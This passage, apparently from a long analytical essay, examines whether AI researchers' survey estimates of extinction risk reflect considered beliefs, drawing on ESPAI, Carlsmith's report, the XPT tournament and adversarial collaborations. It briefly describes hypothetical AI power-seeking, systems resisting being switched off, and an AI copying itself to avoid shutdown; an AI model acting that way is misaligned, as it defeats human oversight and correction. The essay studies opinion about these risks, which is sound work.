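Even researchers who said they had thought "a lot" about AI's social impacts, which the form explained as enough to have their own views, may not have a considered probability of extinction. They may have firm views on mass unemployment and never have thought about extinction.

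### Talking aloud and writing in

Before fielding the survey, AI Impacts also had test respondents take it while saying aloud what they thought each question meant and how they were answering it. Survey designers use this method mainly to catch misreadings, such as someone taking "disempowerment" to mean losing a job. It could also show whether someone reached a number by working through an argument or picked one without much thought.

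AI Impacts says it used these sessions to improve the questions, but doesn't report what anyone said about extinction. Even a dozen transcripts would be better evidence of whether researchers believe the 5% than another thousand survey answers. The transcripts would need careful reading, since people probably think harder when they have to explain their answers to an observer than when they fill in a form alone.

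AI Impacts asks a random subset of respondents to comment in their own words after certain questions. Grace read some of these comments and noticed that a number of people described outcomes that belong under "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" rather than extinction.

Comments that describe specific outcomes count against the idea that respondents answered without thinking. Someone who writes about, say, a permanent dictatorship that runs on AI has understood that the question covers more than extinction and has a definite outcome in mind. But her number may then have little to do with extinction. If she puts 4% on the dictatorship and 1% on everyone dying, 5% is a correct answer to the question but would be misleading in a headline about human extinction. Nobody knows how common this is, because people who write comments are likely to be the ones with something to say.

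In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link for explaining why, and twelve used it. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including long-term risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems". People who refuse for such reasons have an attitude to extinction from AI, even if they don't attach a probability to it.

### How many know the arguments

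A considered probability needs reasons, so it matters whether researchers have encountered the main arguments. In March 2022, before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presented standard arguments that AI poses an existential risk, and asked for their reactions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports that Gates found machine-learning researchers preferred material that was written by other machine-learning researchers, technical, and not too philosophical. This gives some support to the forum writer Violet Hour's impression that many researchers distrust abstract arguments, though it doesn't show that they give such arguments no weight.

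Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used a language model to extract the objections and turned the nine most common into statements for a new survey. They include the claims that human-level AI is too far off to worry about and that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. The interviewees may have held these objections for years, or thought of them in the minute after hearing the argument. We can't tell which from a single interview, because people can give emphatic reasons for opinions they drop a month later, as Zaller and Feldman's respondents did.

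Field's survey went to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated how well they knew certain terms. A third had never heard of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, or had only heard the name. For *instrumental convergence* the share was 63%, and 70% among academics. The term refers to the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to want some of the same things, such as not being switched off. It is a basic step in many arguments that AI could be catastrophic. (Field's abstract states that only 21% had heard of the term, which doesn't fit the detailed results, where 37% knew at least a little about it.)

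People can know the ideas without knowing the terms. In the same survey, 43% had never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or knew only the name, although it is the textbook term for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data, which is roughly what most of them do at work. 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. So at least 14% accepted something like the conclusion without knowing the term for the argument. They may have worked it out, seen it in a film, or found the statement plausible when they read it.

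Other answers suggest mixed feelings. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views by thinking the danger is real but exaggerated, and a small stated probability would fairly summarize that position.

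Field also found that people who thought of future AI as a tool without goals of its own tended to think that risks are overstated and that switching a system off will always work. People who expected AI to act on its own drives tended to disagree with both claims, and knew more of the safety literature. We would expect this pattern if even hasty answers about extinction come from a general picture of what AI is. It is weak evidence against non-attitudes, because people with no real opinion would not answer in a consistent pattern.

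The least concerned people were also the least familiar with the safety terms. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but the causation may run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible seldom read about it. The sample was small, and most of its safety researchers came from a fellowship where Field worked on the study.

### Asking without mentioning extinction

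Every survey so far raised the idea of catastrophe with respondents. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank space for the answer. In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories, allowing up to three categories per answer.

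Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, or about 126 of them. Malicious use came up most often, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues put the response rate at 7.6%, counting the 7,595 people who began the survey. Grace puts it at 4%, which matches the 4,260 people whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues kept. Both rates are low, and lower than ESPAI's.

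The 3.4% for existential risk is a narrow count to compare with ESPAI, whose question also covers disempowerment and loss of control. O'Donovan and colleagues separately counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to the 3.4% gives 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into several categories and many of these worries were about milder outcomes.

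AI Impacts ran ESPAI's 2024 round in December of the same year, which makes it a good comparison. It did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports a median of 10% on the general extinction question, up from 5% in 2023. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. These figures match the chart that Richard Hanania presented as a survey from December 2024, so the chart very probably showed the new round and not old data.

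The newest median is therefore 10%, though the doubling from 5% makes the change look larger than it was. In 2023, about 47% of respondents across the same three versions already gave 10% or more. Because respondents favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, a rise of four or five points in that share was enough to double the median.

The 51% is puzzling given the written worries. If the two surveys reached similar people, at least three quarters of those who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more would have named something else as their greatest worry about AI. This is Bensinger's puzzle about the field's calm, but it arises from survey answers alone.

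The difference between the surveys could have innocent explanations. The risk that worries a researcher most may not be the one she thinks would be worst. She may worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day, than about a one-in-ten chance of something she can't picture. Portfolio also notes that people can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more day to day about other problems. The samples also differed, because O'Donovan and colleagues invited anyone who had posted a paper in certain AI categories, including social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields, whereas ESPAI surveyed only authors at six leading venues.

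Researchers report concern about catastrophic AI risks far more often when they rate a list of scenarios than when they answer an open question. When ESPAI's 2024 respondents rated scenarios for the next thirty years, 46% called powerful AI with badly set goals a substantial or extreme concern, more than ten times the share who raised existential risk unprompted in O'Donovan's survey. Much of the gap comes from the question format, since ESPAI's respondents could mark every scenario as a concern and O'Donovan's had to name one thing. Even in ESPAI, the scenario ranked well below false information, which concerned 83%.

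Few researchers named extinction when given a blank space for one worry, which partly supports Violet Hour's claim that extinction isn't in most researchers' outcome space. If extinction is rarely the first worry that comes to mind, a survey that mentions it prompts a thought most respondents would not have had at that moment, which is a condition for answers constructed on the spot. But a blank space for one worry can't show that extinction is missing from someone's reasoning, because a person who ranks it second would leave it out, just as a person who had never heard of it would.

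One respondent, who was most worried about how people use AI, added that they were "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". O'Donovan and colleagues classified this answer under malicious use. The respondent had clearly heard of rogue AI and set the idea aside, as Violet Hour thinks researchers in general have. Nobody knows how many other respondents did the same without saying so.

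About half the researchers in the sample think that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Of these, 5% raised existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't think so. The difference is in the expected direction, but even in the first group the worry is rare as a main concern.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", and they criticise ESPAI for treating respondents as if they had special access to the future. Their question supports only the narrower conclusion that researchers' main worries are about how people will use the systems. A better test would ask researchers to list every outcome of advanced AI they think worth considering, then ask how likely each one is. The probability of extinction given by those who listed it would be much easier to interpret than the figure from all respondents.

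### A 5% with its working shown

Some people have said exactly where their number comes from. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he made public in 2021. He split the catastrophe into six steps, all to happen by 2070, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
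|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
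| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result equals the ESPAI median, but it covers a narrower question. It leaves out disasters that people cause deliberately with AI, and anything after 2070, so Carlsmith's answer to ESPAI's general question should have been higher.

Carlsmith's 5% clearly reflects a considered belief. He held it outside any survey, and critics can dispute individual steps. Anyone who thinks people will easily notice and stop misbehaving systems, for example, can lower the 40% in the fifth row and see how the total changes. By May 2022, Carlsmith himself had raised his estimate to above 10%.

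The calculation also shows how imprecise the total is. Raising each of the first five estimates by ten percentage points brings it to 12%, and lowering each by ten brings it to 1.8%. Few people could defend 65% over 55% or 75% for any of these steps. Multiplying also biases the total downward, because people hesitate to call any one step nearly certain, and the product of many moderately likely steps is always small. So a person can think through the risk in great detail and still have an imprecise credence.

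### Numbers that change from day to day

Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on alignment before founding his own research organisation, wrote in his 2023 post *My views on "doom"* that he gives different numbers on different days, usually without having learned anything new. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He advised readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures".

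Christiano clearly didn't make up his varying figures, since few people have thought about the question for longer, though an anonymous respondent who gave 33%, 50% and 66% in three successive surveys would seem to have done so. He rules out both 1% and 99%, but the exact figure he gives within that range depends partly on the day.

He also gave separate probabilities for outcomes that the word "doom" groups together. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. For the ten years after the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, he put the chance that most people die at 20% and the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future at 46%. The figures overlap, and the last includes outcomes with neither a takeover nor mass death. His answer to an extinction question would depend heavily on how broadly he interpreted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

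Since then Christiano has expressed more worry in public and given fewer numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano joined OpenAI's board that same week. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also quotes him as saying that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. A single unconditional percentage would hide this strong conditional belief.

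Many other public estimates are conditional or incomplete in similar ways. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time horizon. It also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so the two don't necessarily disagree. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Irving compared the odds to a coin toss. He may have meant a considered 50%, or the "fifty-fifty" that people say when they can't tell which way something will go. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10% and called it absurdly high.

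### One person's two estimates

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given two probabilities for the same event. In 2024 he said that he personally put the existential threat at more than 50%, but didn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. After considering the opinions of everyone he knew, he thought 10% to 20% was plausible. Like most coverage, Axios reports only the lower figure as his estimate.

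Hinton can honestly give two probabilities, one based on his own reasoning and one adjusted for the chance that people he respects are right and he is wrong. Someone whose own reasoning gives 50%, and who gives three times as much weight to colleagues who say 5%, arrives at about 16%. The adjusted figure is usually the better guide for decisions, but the unadjusted one is better for learning what a group of experts has worked out separately, because averaging adjusted figures counts the most influential opinions repeatedly.

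ESPAI asks what probability respondents "put on" extinction, so they can give either their own view or one that takes account of other people's opinions. Those who have barely considered the matter may have only other people's opinions to report. The 5% median has been widely publicised since 2017, so some of them may have been repeating earlier respondents' answers. This is speculation, but asking respondents for both figures would be an easy way to test it.

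Hinton does not claim that any of his numbers is reliable. In a 2026 BBC interview he called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford, who quotes this in his *Financial Times* column, suspects that exchanging such figures is a ritual and may be a way of avoiding serious conversation. He points out that people make predictions to get attention or build a reputation as well as to say what they expect. But Hinton was doubting whether anyone can estimate the risk well, and a person with that doubt can still be sure that the danger is serious.

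### "Earnestly believe"

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, replied, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes this reply and reports that he personally puts the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

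Hubinger says "we" earnestly believe that AI *could* kill everyone, but the probability he gives is his alone, and he gives it as a lower limit. The shared belief is an ordinary one about what is possible, the kind Holton thinks people really have. Colleagues could share it and put the chance at 1% or 60%. Axios suggests that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. That would make it closer to an imprecise credence, though the public tends to hear it as something like the failure rate of an aircraft.

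Many people took the post for marketing when Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of Palisade's interviewees, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. The financial motive is real, but it is a poor explanation for Coxon, who gave up his job to say much the same thing. It seems safe to conclude that the numbers from people who work on the problem full time reflect at least some real belief.

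That conclusion doesn't extend to most of the thousands of people who answered ESPAI, because they are a different group from those who most clearly mean their numbers. SMARTmania notes that Palisade admitted its interviewees were not representative. The team had approached people through its own contacts, mostly those with something to say agreed, and safety teams were overrepresented. By its own account, ESPAI probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, since these companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample.

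### Shading a number for an audience

People may also report a probability different from the one they believe. In an online discussion of surveys of AI risk specialists, one participant said he had twice unintentionally given figures that afterwards seemed uncharacteristically low for him, both times when talking to people who might be put off by high probabilities of transformative AI arriving soon. He had also felt uneasy filling in an apparently anonymous survey in 2020, because he was giving 65% to things he expected respected colleagues to put at 10%, but he gave his real numbers there.

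The numbers he shaded were about when AI would transform the world, not about extinction, and one person's recollection is weak evidence. Still, his account of how social pressure can affect a stated probability is plausible. He could tell that his stated numbers were off because he had a credence to compare them with. A respondent who forms her estimate while answering has no prior credence to check it against, so her sense of what a reasonable person would say may shape her number without her noticing.

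Social pressure can push researchers' stated probabilities up or down, since 30% would sound alarmist in most university departments and 0.1% might sound complacent among people who work on AI risk. A second participant in the discussion pointed out that if fear of seeming strange lowered public estimates, anonymous surveys should give higher figures than named individuals do, and in general they had not.

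ESPAI's respondents fill in a form alone, which should reduce social pressure, though they can see who is asking. In 2022 Grace sent out invitations under various names and logos, including those of Oxford University, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts itself, and found no systematic difference in response rates. AI Impacts cautions that this was not a careful experiment, and the finding does not cover the answers people gave. Randomly assigning the name on the invitation and comparing the probabilities would show whether researchers give higher numbers to an organisation they expect to be worried about AI.

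## Whether the numbers hold up over time and under argument

Hardly anyone has put the same question to the same AI researchers twice to see whether their numbers hold.

### A steady median from different people

ESPAI's median for the "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, but different people answered each time, so this doesn't show whether individual researchers' answers were stable. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers answer 1%, 20 answer 5% and 40 answer 20%. If the 1% and 20% groups swap answers a year later, the median is still 5%, even though 80 people have changed their answers by a factor of 20.

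Although the median held steady, the share of respondents who gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. With 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, chance can't explain a drop that large. Grace and colleagues recruited from four more publication venues in 2023, but found that researchers from the new and old venues had similar opinions.

The median stayed at 5% because so many respondents gave exactly that figure. The data can't show whether individual researchers became less worried or whether less worried researchers responded. The rise in the 2024 round could likewise reflect either changed views or different respondents.

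### Researchers who answered twice

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) came closest to a retest in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, and 84 replied. Of these, 68 answered the five-outcome question in both years, with the same definition of high-level machine intelligence.

Zhang and colleagues turned each person's five percentages into a single score. They multiplied the share given to "extremely good" by 2, "on balance good" by 1, "more or less neutral" by 0, "on balance bad" by −1 and "extremely bad" by −2, and added the results. The average score was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019.

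The average score hardly changed, but many individuals' scores probably did. Zhang and colleagues' published standard errors imply that individual changes in score had a standard deviation of about 0.76, compared with about 0.71 for scores across people in 2016. If scores were equally spread out in both years, the correlation between people's first and second scores was only about 0.4. Zaller and Feldman found a correlation of 0.68 for Americans' views on job guarantees, though their interviews were a month apart, not three years.

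This doesn't show whether individuals' probabilities of extinction were stable. The score depends mostly on the other outcomes. A researcher who doubled her probability of "extremely bad" from 5% to 10%, taking the 5 points from "neutral", would lower her score by only 0.10. Zhang and colleagues did not report how individuals' answers to "extremely bad" changed.

Their timing results are harder to interpret. Of the people who answered the same timing question twice, 22 gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 40 years. Their median for 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, although the deadline was now three years later. Another 27 gave the number of years until the probability reached a certain level, and their median for a 50% chance went from 47 years to 40. The first group seemed to have become much more doubtful, while the second had not. Groups this small can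 differ by chance, but the question's format may also have affected the apparent change in forecasts.

A newer panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people every month. They include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters*, people with a record of very accurate forecasts on short-run questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 with their answers nine months later.

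Participants forecast how large an impact AI would have on society by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About a quarter of participants changed their forecasts by more than a whole level, which is the difference between credit cards and electricity. Of all participants, 15% moved up by that much and 11% moved down, so most of these changes cancelled out.

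AI improved quickly during those nine months, so the overall rise looks like learning. The people who went down by more than a level are harder to explain. Some may have had good reasons, such as businesses adopting AI more slowly than they had expected, but others may just have answered differently on another day.

LEAP has also asked about catastrophe, though it would need to repeat the question to allow a comparison over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts from May and June 2026 for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

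Asking experts for the probability of catastrophe under both rapid and slow AI progress helps separate learning from noise. Suppose an expert answers 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress and, ignoring anything in between, thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be rapid. Her overall probability of catastrophe should be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If a year of fast progress raises her 20% to 50%, her overall probability should rise to 6%, and that change would be sound learning. If her view of the pace stayed the same and she could name no other reason, the same rise would suggest that she had held her earlier number only loosely.

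### Four months of trying to persuade

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the XPT, tested how well people's forecasts hold up under argument. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers to humanity made forecasts, joined teams, and explained their reasoning to one another. They could earn money by writing explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay for accuracy, the institute rewarded participants on long-run questions for predicting the others' forecasts.

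Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, gives these median probabilities of AI causing extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people being left alive:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both groups gave higher probabilities for longer periods, as they should, and the superforecasters were willing to give numbers far below 1%. In a survey after the tournament, both groups also gave higher probabilities of extinction by 2100 when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with the 0.225% the same people had given without that assumption, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The follow-up survey didn't define extinction, which may explain some of the difference, but we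 would expect an increase from people who think the danger comes from very capable AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side's arguments materially moved the other. They say this would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence by the rules of probability, but less so if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support of the second explanation, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

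Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One recalled that a single early forecast had taken about 90 minutes, and that teammates often took more than a week to respond, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another doubted that he had ever changed his mind in a comment thread. A third wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". If many participants barely engaged with the other side's case, the tournament was a weak test of whether that case would change their forecasts.

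Many participants also dropped out, including 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters, according to a commenter there. People who lost interest or found they had no firm view may have been especially likely to leave, which would make the views of those who stayed look firmer than those of everyone who signed up.

The experts were also unlike typical AI researchers. About 42% of them, and 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long discussed extinction from AI. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, said that most of the experts had "considered pre-existing views on the topics". That is plausible, but we can't assume the same of people who answered AI Impacts' emailed survey.

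### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute responded to such criticisms with a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The eleven "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two experts, had each put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of them.

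For eight weeks, participants debated online and held moderated video calls with someone from the other side. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours, compared with the 16 minutes that a typical ESPAI respondent spent on the whole survey. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a near-permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100:

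| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The highest and lowest starting estimates differed by a factor of 650 million. The groups ended slightly closer together, but argument explains little of the change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, the kind of point that might have come from the debate. Another lowered the estimate after deciding that AI was more likely to take over than to kill everyone.

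Six skeptics raised their estimates, one of them only to correct a typing error. ESPAI respondents don't get a chance to correct theirs.

The skeptics moved surprisingly little towards the views of people they had spent weeks getting to know. If a skeptic at 0.1% had thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that the other side's 25% was the right estimate, averaging the two with those weights would have taken her to about 1.3%. The median skeptic moved to 0.12%, which corresponds to a weight of less than one in a thousand. She might already have allowed for the other side's view before the project began, but with an overall figure of 0.1%, she can't have given the 25% a weight of more than one in 250.

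She may have had a reason for giving it so little weight. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics tended to doubt that theoretical arguments with many steps are useful for forecasting, while the concerned group relied on them more readily. The skeptics' view resembles the conservative epistemology that Violet Hour attributed to machine-learning researchers, and this finding is better evidence than Violet Hour had that people hold such a view. But these skeptics gave low probabilities, explained them and mostly stood by them, so their distrust of abstract arguments did not keep them from having a credence.

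### Conviction or loyalty to a camp

People can give the same probability for months either because they have good reasons for it or because their friends would think less of them if they changed it. The adversarial collaboration provides some evidence for each explanation.

The best evidence that participants believed their estimates is that they could say in advance what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues had them look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their long-run estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Skeptics would worry more after such a finding, and concerned participants would worry less if there were none by 2030.

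Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a good crux for someone whose initial estimate is 25%. She thinks the crux event has a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate will fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might have later, weighted by how likely each is. If she expects her estimate to rise on average, she should raise it now.

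This is only weak evidence that participants' beliefs were coherent. They gave three of the four figures, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the fourth, the estimate for the case in which the event does not happen, so the sum works out automatically. But participants had to think about what would change their estimates and by how much, which few survey respondents do.

The expected changes were small. One of the best cruxes would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. For a skeptic, this is partly arithmetic. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%, because the average of her possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. So a skeptic who hardly changes her estimate in two months may be behaving consistently with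 it.

One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but they can't rule out that participants wanted to agree with their friends. In the earlier tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Someone's estimate for AI may therefore partly reflect how dangerous they think the world is in general.

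Even if loyalty explains much of the firmness, the numbers could still be sincere beliefs. People adopt many of their sincere beliefs from their friends and defend them stubbornly. Loyalty would undermine the survey numbers only if participants gave one number to show which side they were on, but privately thought and planned as if another were true. The skeptics don't seem to have done this. Several said they found even their own low estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

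Some participants stood by their numbers but called them rough. One described the estimate as a back-of-the-envelope figure, and another thought long-term forecasts were very unreliable. This is consistent with imprecise credences. A person can be sure the risk is far below 1% and give the same figure each time out of habit, without any reason to prefer 0.1% to 0.05%.

Scientists also rarely abandon their theories after adversarial collaborations on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one described some change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Experts often keep views they have thought about carefully, so the XPT participants' resistance to argument is not a special reason to doubt their numbers.

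### An evening that moved the newcomers

A less prepared public audience was easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Soares at Harvard in March 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, talked for about 35 with Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions for 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered a survey before and after the event.

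The main question was ESPAI's general extinction question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. The median answer was 40–60% (labelled "roughly a coin flip" on the form) before the event and 60–80% afterwards. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

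The newcomers moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments before that day | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining respondent had heard nothing about the arguments. The "experts" rated their own expertise, and only two of them changed their estimates, so the group's apparent drop means little.

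Before the event, people's familiarity with the arguments had no significant connection with their estimates, but people differed greatly in how easily they changed those estimates. The same may be true of AI researchers. If so, the matching medians of ESPAI's thoughtful and less thoughtful respondents are little evidence of how many of them would keep their view after a good talk.

The newcomers may have had opinions and revised them, since people who hear serious arguments for the first time ought to move more than those who already know them. We would also expect the experts not to move if Soares had told them nothing new. Kestin and Soares treat the changes as real updating, partly because people also became more confident. On a five-point scale, average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and by 0.80 among those who had known only a little.

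But rising confidence also fits Zaller and Feldman's account. Someone who has just spent an hour on the case for doom has many reasons for worry in mind and feels sure of her answer, like the teacher in their study. A second survey a month after the talk would have helped, because estimates that stayed up would probably mean the newcomers had learned something, while a drop would mean the talk had only changed what was on their minds that evening.

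The survey has other weaknesses. It had no comparison group, the speaker helped to write the study, and people may have given the answer he seemed to want. Most respondents came to a talk about a book with an alarming title, and they weren't AI researchers. The ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide, so a move from 41% to 59% wouldn't register, while a move from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points.

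### What a retest of the survey would need

Nobody seems to have published a retest of individual answers to ESPAI's extinction questions. AI Impacts could run one if it can still match answers to email addresses, as Zhang and colleagues did with the 2016 respondents.

A survey should ask each person the same question at least three times, with the same wording. As in Converse's interviews, the third answer helps to separate random variation from real change. Suppose the second survey comes three weeks after the first, with no big news between them, and the third comes a year later. If the correlation with the first answers is 0.5 after three weeks and still 0.5 after a year, the answers are noisy but the underlying views are stable. If it is 0.9 after three weeks and 0.5 after a year, people had definite views and have changed them. A correlation near zero after three weeks would suggest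 that people had almost no view to measure.

AI Impacts would have to compare answers by ratio as well as by difference. Moves from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first is a fivefold increase in the stated risk. Because people round, a change from 5% to 10% may mean very little. If the survey asked for a range each time, AI Impacts could check whether a person's second number fell within her first range. If it did, her belief may have been imprecise but unchanged.

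Between surveys, AI Impacts could randomly assign a third of its respondents to read the strongest case for worrying about AI catastrophe, a third to read the strongest case against, and the rest to read something unrelated. Carefully considered estimates could still change, but they should change less among people who had already heard the arguments, and most people who changed their estimates should still hold the new ones months later. AI Impacts could also ask respondents beforehand what evidence would change their estimates and by how much, then check whether the estimates changed accordingly when such evidence appeared.

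Surveys also have to ask respondents for their own probability. LEAP once asked experts what share of its panelists would say in 2030 that AI had come closest to a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. However steady that figure is, it is a prediction of what other people will say, not the experts' own probability of the scenario. According to a discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first reported the 23% as a probability and changed the wording after a reader objected.

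About 24% of the 2016 respondents replied to Zhang and colleagues. At that rate, a retest of the 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question in 2023 would reach about 320, enough to measure how far individuals' answers move. Those who replied would probably be more interested in the subject, and also likely to have steadier views. AI Impacts already has everyone's first answers, so it could check whether those who replied had given unusual probabilities or thought unusually hard about the subject, but it couldn't find out how steady the others' views would have been.

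## Whether researchers act as their numbers suggest

A researcher can give the same probability for years without acting on it. Bensinger thought that if about half of machine learning researchers really gave their field's work at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, they would sound worried, yet he saw little concern on social media or at mainstream venues.

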